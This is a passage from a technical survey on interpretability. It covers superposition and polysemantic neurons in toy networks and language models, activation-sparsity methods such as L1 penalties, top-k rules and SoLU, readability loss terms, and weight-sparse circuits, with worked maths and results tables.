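The smallest case has two equally important features and one neuron. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when present its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The biases are zero for now.

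If the neuron stores only the first feature, the network always outputs zero for the second. The second feature is present with probability $p$. Its squared value averages 1/3 when it is present and is 0 when it is absent, so dropping it adds $p/3$ to the average squared error.

The neuron can instead store the features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. Its value is then $x_1-x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Both outputs are exact if at most one feature is present. If both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is

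$$\int_0^1 s^2\cdot 2(1-s)\,ds=\tfrac16$$

Two such errors add up to 1/3, and both features are present with probability $p^2$, so sharing gives an expected error of $p^2/3$. At $p=0.1$ this is about 0.0033, a tenth of the 0.033 from dropping a feature.

With biases, the network can guess the dropped feature at its mean, $p/2$, which reduces the cost of dropping it to the feature's variance. Dedicating the neuron to one feature then beats this form of sharing when

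$$\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}<\frac{p^2}{3}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac47$$

Even then, the neuron need not be monosemantic. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases and found that common, important features can get nearly equal weights of the same sign. The neuron then stores roughly their sum, and each output is their average. The loss is $p/3-p^2/4$, the same as for a dedicated neuron with a good guess.

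Shared storage can also mislead an auditor who uses a linear probe. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a case where each feature is either on or off. At $p=0.1$, a ReLU reading of the shared neuron accounts for 89% of each feature's variance, and this figure approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A linear probe never accounts for more than 50%, so a low probe score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

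### Dropping, sharing or dedicating

Importance matters as well as frequency. Give the first feature an importance of 1 and the second an importance of $I$, again with zero biases. Dropping the second costs $Ip/3$, dropping the first costs $p/3$, and sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing is the cheapest of the three when

$$\frac{p}{2-p}<I<\frac{2-p}{p}$$

| Probability that each feature is present | Importance of the second feature at which sharing is cheapest |
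|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 to 199 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 to 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 3 |
| 1 | never |

At $p=0.1$, the network does better by dropping a feature only if that feature is less than about 1/19 as important as its partner. As the feature's importance rises past that limit, its best weight jumps from 0 to −1, because sharing the neuron becomes better than dropping the feature, with no gradual change between the two arrangements.

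Elhage and colleagues checked this by training ten networks at each combination of frequency and importance, and found similarly sharp boundaries. In McGrath's exact solution, however, the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one arrangement to another. Networks can also drop features for reasons other than importance. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow versions of the same network leave some features out even when all features are equally frequent and important, while wide versions represent them all.

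### How much of a dimension does each feature get?

Elhage and colleagues measure sharing by the fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i=1$. Two features pointing in opposite directions each have $D_i=1/(1+1)=1/2$. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane each have $D_i=1/(1+\frac14+\frac14)=2/3$, and these add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

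Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity. The capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training should allocate capacity where it reduces the loss most. If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, several features can share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would help each of them equally. If each increase helps more than the last, it is best to give a feature a whole dimension or none.

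They solved this for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. Which case applies depends on the kurtosis $k$, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Sharing requires $k>3$, where 3 is the value for a bell curve. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be $+a$ or $-a$, the kurtosis is $1/p$, so it has to be present less than a third of the time. The best capacity for a feature of importance $v_i$ is then

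$$C_i=\frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda}-\frac{2}{k-3}$$

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The number $\lambda$ acts as a price, set so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons. Features more important than $\lambda$ get a full dimension, those below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get nothing, and those in between share.

Widening the layer makes dimensions less scarce, so some features that were sharing get their own, but others that the network used to drop begin to share. With $k=10$ and importance proportional to 1/rank, so that the tenth feature matters a tenth as much as the first, about 78% of the stored features share at any width until the network runs out of features to add. If importance instead falls by 30% with each rank, only about four features share, however wide the layer is. Whether a wider layer reduces the fraction of stored features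 that share therefore depends on how many moderately useful features the data contain. Elhage and colleagues list the shape of this importance curve in real models as an open question.

### From shared directions to mixed neurons

Overlapping feature directions and polysemantic neurons are separate problems. Even when feature directions are orthogonal, every neuron can respond to a mix of features if those directions don't line up with individual neurons. The first toy network has no ReLU on its hidden layer, so if that layer has more than one unit, nothing ties features to individual units.

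Elhage and colleagues therefore built another network, with a ReLU on each of its 40 hidden neurons, and trained it to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each feature needs one neuron for positive values and another for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 1%, many were polysemantic, though neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

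Many of the mixed neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. An auditor who looked only at the inputs that most strongly activated such a neuron would probably see one clear meaning and miss the rest.

A shortage of neurons isn't the only reason features share them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random starting weights, combined with either noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity, produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't show that the model had too few neurons.

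### What happens in wider language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used nearly the same toy network to study how the loss falls with width. They varied the amount of sharing through weight decay, which shrinks weights during training much as an L2 penalty would. With strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. With decay reversed, so that short directions grew towards length 1, the network stored all the features in overlapping directions.

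Extra width helped the two kinds of network differently. In networks with little sharing, most of the loss came from dropped features. If a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.2, doubling the width ideally reduces this loss by only about 13%. In networks with strong sharing, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of frequency patterns, because the squared overlaps between directions shrank in inverse proportion to the width. Networks that shared more also had lower losses at the same width.

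Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final list of numbers into predictions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as $m$ to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the −1 expected from the toy network.

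This is weaker evidence of learned sharing than it may seem. More than 50,000 tokens can't all fit at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Auditors usually want to find features more abstract than tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support a link between superposition and scaling, but that the mechanism is not yet established.

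If the pattern holds for other features, quadrupling the width halves the typical overlap between two directions, which should make each direction easier to isolate. But a wider model can also store more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that when only a few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can store in a form that a linear reader can access can grow exponentially with the layer's width.

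### Are larger models easier for people to interpret?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was the most direct early test. It started from the idea that larger models could have separate units for more features. The study compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about one million to 400 million images, and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units.

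Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With natural images as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to interpret, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from slightly less extreme parts of a unit's activation range. One would expect this if units have one dominant meaning and several weaker ones, as in the absolute-value network, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

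These models are small by current standards, and they differed in design as well as size. The study also relied on the assumption that features line up with single units. A newer experiment, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), avoids that assumption by using sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. For the 377 participants, the features of the four general-purpose models were harder to interpret than those of conventionally trained models of the same size. Performance on standard tasks was not clearly related to how interpretable a model's features were.

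Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, reports the opposite trend for language models trained to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and added a module just before the model's final prediction. The module splits the model's internal state into three parts:

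$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part contains the labelled concepts, the second contains concepts the model discovers during training, and the third contains whatever remains unexplained. The team trained two kinds of model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens, with computing budgets that varied by a factor of about 1,000. They tried four to six model sizes at each of four budgets.

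Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four scores improved with computation: how accurately the module detected labelled concepts, how little the labelled and discovered parts duplicated each other, how much of each prediction came through concepts, and how well the words a concept promoted matched its label. The first two depended mostly on model size, and the last mostly on the amount of training data.

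The team used the small models to forecast the scores of Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Score | Forecast from total computation | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction through concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match with labels, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Duplication between labelled and discovered parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |

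Guide Labs describes the duplication score as better than predicted, but it was much worse than the 0.62 that a second forecast predicted. That forecast treated model size and training data separately and fitted the small models more closely. It is therefore uncertain how duplication will change in still larger models.

The design also favours larger models, because the concept library stays the same size as the backbone grows. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Its 33,000 concept directions still have to overlap in a space of a few thousand dimensions, although Madsen and colleagues say that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own learned direction. The labels remove the need to search for those directions after training. Ordinary language models have no such labels, so these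 results don't show that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow.

### What follows for a model that has to economise

When features are rare, training a model to do as much as possible with a fixed number of neurons favors sharing neurons among features. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network with superposition may perform as well as a much larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning. An L1 penalty on activity removed the sharing from their toy networks but raised the loss. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. If that works, it would reduce the cost of a model but leave an auditor with more overlapping features to separate.

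The argument depends on neurons being scarce. If only the neurons active on each input used compute, a network could replace a shared neuron with several dedicated ones and use about the same amount. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) reports more monosemantic representations as routing becomes sparser. Neurons also need not be scarce when connections are limited instead, because a network can then be very wide and still have few nonzero weights.

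Toy networks can show that this kind of sharing is possible and when it reduces the loss, but not how common it is in language models. Researchers choose the toy features in advance and usually make them independent, whereas related features in language often occur together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that overlap between such features can carry meaning. If so, treating all overlap as interference would overstate the problem. Correlations also changed the arrangement of features in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which tended to put features that occur together at right angles and features that never occur together in opposite directions.

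Features are even harder to count in a real model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet as a sign of superposition, since the model has far fewer dimensions. But the researchers who extracted them chose the size of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and most entries in the largest one stayed inactive when they checked. The count is good evidence of superposition only to the extent that the entries match features the model uses. To test that, auditors would have to change those features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

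## Do penalties on activity and other added loss terms make neurons easier to read?

A limit on width makes neurons scarce, which makes features more likely to share them. A limit on activity lets a layer have any number of neurons, as long as few fire on any one input. This removes one reason for sharing, and several teams have tried such limits in the hope that auditors could then read single neurons. Others have added loss terms that reward readability directly.

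### Three ways to keep most neurons quiet

Suppose that four neurons in a layer have activations of 4, 3, 0.5 and 0.5.

- An L1 penalty tends to push the weak activations to zero, unless they lower the prediction loss by more than they cost, and to shrink the strong ones a little.
- A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the result is 4, 3, 0 and 0.
- A competitive activation function makes each neuron's output depend on the others. One such function, the softmax linear unit, turns these activations into about 2.8, 0.8, 0.01 and 0.01.

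None of these methods depends on what makes a neuron fire, and neither does the energy that spikes use. If chemical formulas and French poems never appear together, one neuron that responds to both incurs the same L1 penalty as two separate neurons would. If two features often appear together, a top-k rule can even encourage sharing, because one neuron for the combination takes up one place instead of two. When there are spare neurons, sparse activity allows each neuron to have a single meaning but doesn't require it. The disentanglement theorem does tie a neuron's meaning to its energy use, but under stricter conditions than these methods impose.

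### How an L1 penalty can create shared neurons

Random starting weights, combined with noise or an activity penalty, can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with neurons to spare. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity, and their analysis of the L1 penalty shows how it happens. In a small network like the toy networks of the previous section, let $W_{ik}$ be the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. Leaving aside interference and constant factors, training changes the size of this weight at the rate

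$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt}=\bigl(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\bigr)|W_{ik}|-\lambda$$

The benefit of storing the feature is proportional to the weight, but the penalty $\lambda$ is the same for every nonzero weight. Weights above $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow, while smaller ones shrink. As the network stores the feature more fully, this threshold rises until only one neuron represents the feature.

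That neuron is usually the one that happened to start with the largest random weight. In a layer of $m$ neurons, two given features end up on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. Half of these pairs have weights of opposite sign. The ReLU at the output then removes the interference, and nothing in training separates the two features. With $n$ features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

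$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths fitted the formula. But only one feature was active at a time in these experiments, so sharing never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, training would push toward separating them, so real data may produce fewer shared neurons.

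Demonstrating superposition therefore takes more than a list of what each neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues point out that one also has to show that the feature directions overlap and that the layer holds more recoverable features than neurons.

### Softmax linear units

In June 2022, three months before the paper on toy networks, a team at Anthropic tried to make the neurons of large language models readable by changing one function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward networks with

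$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

This function suppresses features that are spread over many neurons. For example, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but the function reduces the first to about 3.8 and the second to 1.

The change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored the lost performance. With it, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

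Team members then spent one or two minutes on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The team looked at 60 neurons per model, so the 64-layer model's nine-point increase is about one standard error and could be chance.

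LayerNorm also let the model use features that the evaluators could easily miss. The new activation function shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, but LayerNorm can enlarge it again before it reaches the next layer. The evaluators looked at activations before LayerNorm, where such a feature is barely visible. To check for this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher did not sort the examples blind. The result is consistent with the recovery in performance once the team added LayerNorm.

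Elhage and colleagues concluded that their change made some features easier to read and probably made others harder, but they still considered it an improvement. In a note added later, they were more pessimistic about their measure because they had come to think that strong activations are a poor guide to weaker ones once a designer optimises the strong ones.

### Top-k rules in language models

A top-k rule sets weak activations to exactly zero, so they can't carry features the way small nonzero activations can. In *Training for Interpretability*, the blogger hisku compared this rule with three penalties in a model of about 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models. The polysemanticity score measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over different kinds of context. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, measures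 prediction error.

| Change to training | Perplexity | Polysemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | baseline |
| L1 penalty on activity | about 22.8 | about 5% lower |
| Top-k, with 10% of neurons allowed to fire | about 20.5 | about 30% lower |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | about 21.3 | about 15% higher |
| Penalty on the polysemanticity score | about 20.3 | about 20% lower |

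The correlation penalty reduced correlation between neurons by about 40%, but uncorrelated neurons can still each respond to a mixture of features. The top-k rule did best, although about 35% of its neurons never fired on the test text. When hisku judged 20 neurons from each model by eye, 9 had a clear single meaning in the top-k model, compared with 5 in the ordinary model. That difference is too small to add much evidence beyond the scores.

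Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) went much further in *Sparse Transformer*. Their main model, also trained on TinyStories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only eight neurons per layer can fire on a token. They tested descriptions of 100 of its neurons, much as Herbst and colleagues did for experts. However, their score was the share of passages that the language model judged correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

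| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Top-k | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone raised the score by only 0.06, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity. This is the best evidence that such a limit can make neurons readable, because training did not optimise the score. But the active passages in the test were skewed towards strong activations, and children's stories contain few abstract features.

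To achieve this gain, the top-k model needs eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss, and it has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. Using 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that lowering the limit from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

They also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. For each neuron in the copy, about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what it responded to. One neuron in the copy responded to body parts, time expressions and the verbs that follow "they". This looks like the compression that superposition theory describes. However, the copy had fewer neurons and no limit on activity, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

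Larger models trained on web text have lost more performance. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, kept only the top 64 of the residual stream's 1,024 or 2,048 entries in all but the last two layers. Each entry became more selective about which tokens it responded to. In the largest model, with 24 layers, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, which is worse than the 11.22 of an ordinary model with only eight layers. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although the paper describes the differences in accuracy as just a few points.

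### Loss terms that reward readability

A developer can also add a measure of readability to the loss, for example by attaching sparse autoencoders to the model during training and adding their loss to the model's own. This rewards activations that a few dictionary features can reproduce. One trial used a four-layer character-level model of width 64, trained on Shakespeare. New autoencoders trained afterwards reproduced its activations with less damage to its predictions than autoencoders trained on an ordinary model, though the improvement was less reliable in one layer. The model's own loss was also slightly lower, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting. Better reconstruction doesn't show that each feature has one meaning, because a model could improve reconstruction by combining several meanings in one feature.

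*SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) added two loss terms to the training of a one-layer transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One reduces the overlap between important words' representations and those of other words, and the other encourages overlap between related words. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0% on one dataset and fell from 80.1% to 78.5% on the other. Most of this change came from an extra module that picks out important words, since accuracy was 72.6% and 78.4% with the module alone.

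To measure interpretability, Chang and colleagues deleted the 30% of words to which the model gave the most capacity and recorded how far accuracy fell. Adding the loss terms increased the drop from 4.0 to 17.2 percentage points on the first dataset and from 3.5 to 28.5 on the second. But the loss terms direct capacity to important words, so the larger drop mainly confirms that they worked as intended and doesn't show whether any neuron has a single meaning.

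For image models, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, used a score that is high when a unit responds to similar images:

$$MS_k=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_{kn}\,a_{km}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_{kn}\,a_{km}}$$

Here $a_{kn}$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate, fixed model. The researchers first added the score to the training of sparse autoencoders, then used it to fine-tune two image models, ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and CLIP-ViT-B/32 (about 88 million in its image encoder).

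With the penalty, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 80.3% to 80.9% for ResNet-50 and hardly changed for CLIP. ResNet-50 improved at only one of four penalty strengths, and at the other three its accuracy was slightly lower than without the penalty. The penalty therefore seems to do almost no harm to accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to help. The evidence that the fine-tuned models became more readable consists of example images. In one comparison, a unit responded to 2,837 images without the penalty, while a unit of the same rank responded to 73 with it, and those 73 were much more alike.

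### Putting concepts where auditors want them

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 entries in the residual stream of Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, as flags for the concepts of dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should be high when the text the model is writing requires knowledge of its concept, and zero otherwise.

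In the first of two training stages, the software wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, so the model could use them without computing them. In the second, the software stopped supplying the values, and an auxiliary loss penalized the squared difference between the model's own flags and the correct ones. After training, the flags were reliable from about the fifth layer onwards, and perplexity on a standard test text had risen only from 11.04 to 11.16.

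The model also came to rely on the flags. When Ye and Cui asked for a funny story with the animal flag forced on and the dog flag forced off, the model wrote about owls and squirrels. They show several such examples but don't report how often the method works across a large set of prompts.

They attribute this reliance to efficiency pressure. They argue that the residual stream has limited room, so training gradually removes second copies of a concept. To test this, they trained linear probes to detect each concept from the other 3,056 entries. The probes averaged 71.9% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for probes on the full residual stream of the original model. For finance, a concept without a flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%.

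This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. The first stage supplied perfect labels at every layer, which could have taught the model to rely on the flags even if it had plenty of room. Once it did, the model needed the old copies less, and they could have faded as the weights changed. A linear probe can also miss a feature that shares storage with others, so lower accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone.

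A better test would vary how much space the model has in the stream. If efficiency pressure is the cause, the old copies should fade more in a narrower model, or when the flags take up more of the stream. Ye and Cui reserved up to 128 entries, but for those models they report only perplexity, which rose to 12.22. The increase shows that the entries were useful, but it doesn't show that the model deleted its copies to free up space.

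Information about a concept also remains outside its flag, which is a drawback for auditors. Probes could still detect programming from the other entries with 93.2% accuracy, compared with 97.5% originally, so the model might be able to use the concept while its flag is off. Each flag also needs training text with reliable labels, and these are much harder to get for a concept like deception than for one like dogs.

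### Better neurons or only better scores?

A network can improve a readability score without becoming easier to understand. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied their loss term directly to the last layer of an image model, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They solved this by applying the term to a new layer they added, so the most readable units were not part of the original network.

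Many scores also depend mainly on strong activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined a common shortcut for judging sparse autoencoders, which combines sparsity, reconstruction error and the share of dead features. The shortcut correlated at 0.71 with how consistent a feature's meaning was at its strongest activations, but at only 0.36 with consistency across all activations. Selecting autoencoders this way could therefore favor features whose meaning seems consistent in their strongest examples but is mixed elsewhere.

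Some measures wrongly count a neuron as mixing unrelated concepts when it responds to one word with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied neurons that fire for "bank" whether it means a lender or a riverside. Standard measures treat this as two unrelated concepts compressed into one neuron. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, however, the neurons that fired overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Many of these neurons may detect the word rather than its meanings. A penalty based on such a measure would discourage neurons that an auditor could easily label.

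Improvement on a separate measure is better evidence. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested their loss term this way in sparse autoencoders. For each unit, they measured the share of activating images that belonged to the most common ImageNet class, which depends on human labels rather than on the similarity score. The loss term raised this share in all 12 combinations they tried, in the best case from 15% to 72%. They did not report this share for the fine-tuned image models.

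### Models made sparse for speed

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many language models develop sparse activity even without an explicit penalty, including models whose smooth activation functions rarely give exact zeros. In the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-H, about 93% of feed-forward neurons are inactive on average, according to *BitSparse* (2026). This sparsity is evidently not enough to give each neuron one meaning, since ordinary language models still have many polysemantic neurons.

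Developers now have a commercial reason to make activations sparser. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wrote software that lets graphics chips skip inactive neurons. Using ReLU neurons and a mild L1 penalty, they made more than 99% of activations zero with a negligible effect on performance. Models with billions of parameters then ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. Their L1 penalty reduced performance far less than hisku's did, possibly because hisku's small model had a different activation function.

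Cetin and colleagues set out to measure gains in speed, energy and memory. At 99% sparsity, their models are sparser than Nemotron-H but less sparse than the top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues, in which 99.9% of neurons are inactive. No published study appears to have tested whether making a language model sparse for speed also makes its neurons easier to read. Applying the same description test at several L1 penalty strengths, with weak activations included, would show whether readability improves along with speed.

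## Do models with few connections have circuits that people can follow?

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, an auditor would still have to work out how neurons combine to produce an answer. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream, which gives it thousands of connections. Some of these connections are misleading. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, connections between features have to pass through the narrow residual stream, where they overlap. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them, called an interference weight, that looks like part of a mechanism.

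Training for weight sparsity penalizes a model's connections, and an auditor then tries to read its circuits. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI calls this training a very straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain, though at a "terrible cost" in computation.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. Each model started dense, but after every training step the team kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. The number of weights kept fell steadily over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. This mild limit made circuits smaller for a given level of ability, but a much tighter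 limit worsened the trade-off between circuit size and ability.

Each of the 20 test tasks asks the model to choose between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers leave the model's weights alone and train an on-off switch for every node. A node that is off stays at its average activation. The switches minimise

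$$\text{task loss} + k\times(\text{number of nodes left on})$$

Gao and colleagues then took the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. A sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuits were also necessary, because performance on the task collapsed when the team switched off only the circuit's nodes.

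### How the model closes a string

The clearest example has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a query $q$ from the current token with a key $k_j$ from each token so far and copies a weighted average of their values $v_j$:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{qk_j}}{\sum_i e^{qk_i}}, \qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_jv_j$$

In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the head always attends to a quotation mark.

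Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The head then puts $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or about 88%, of its weight on the mark. Suppose also that the value is +1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The head then outputs 0.88 for a double mark or −0.88 for a single one, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think an auditor could therefore trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of its nodes have a single meaning throughout the training data.

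### A failure that the circuit predicted

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat, or with two if it is a list inside a list. To determine the nesting depth at the current position, the model uses one attention head to detect opening brackets and average this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head to check whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

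Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. If the circuit describes the model correctly, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets, as if it were nested.

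The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs, and the complete model made those mistakes. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, and it comes close to the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding a mechanism.

But the bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its simplified form has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers had to remove redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate, and they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task. They studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

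### What the missing connections cost

When the total number of parameters is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and the model more capable. The wider model has more neurons, fewer connections per neuron, and more possible places to put those connections.

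Because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of comparable dense ones, training that would otherwise cost \$10,000 could cost \$1 million to \$10 million. One reason is that graphics chips process scattered zeros slowly. The training software also has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, before it can identify the largest. The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, and when Gao and colleagues tried to discard most of these averages, the models trained noticeably worse. Starting with a dense model adds more computation.

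Better software could recover part of this lost efficiency. Nvidia's chips can run up to twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, although Gao and colleagues generally saw smaller gains. Even a chip designed for scattered zeros would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so they conclude that such models can't be as efficient as dense ones.

Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. Longer training may not help, because it lowered the models' loss on ordinary code but generally made the circuits larger.

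### Is a small circuit an understood one?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models on two tasks about pronouns, and less consistently on a third task about question marks. Drori then looked for cases where the circuits misrepresented how the model works.

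A small, accurate circuit doesn't prove that the model works the way the circuit does. In one test, a circuit had to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a pattern the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This was larger than the circuit for the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes.

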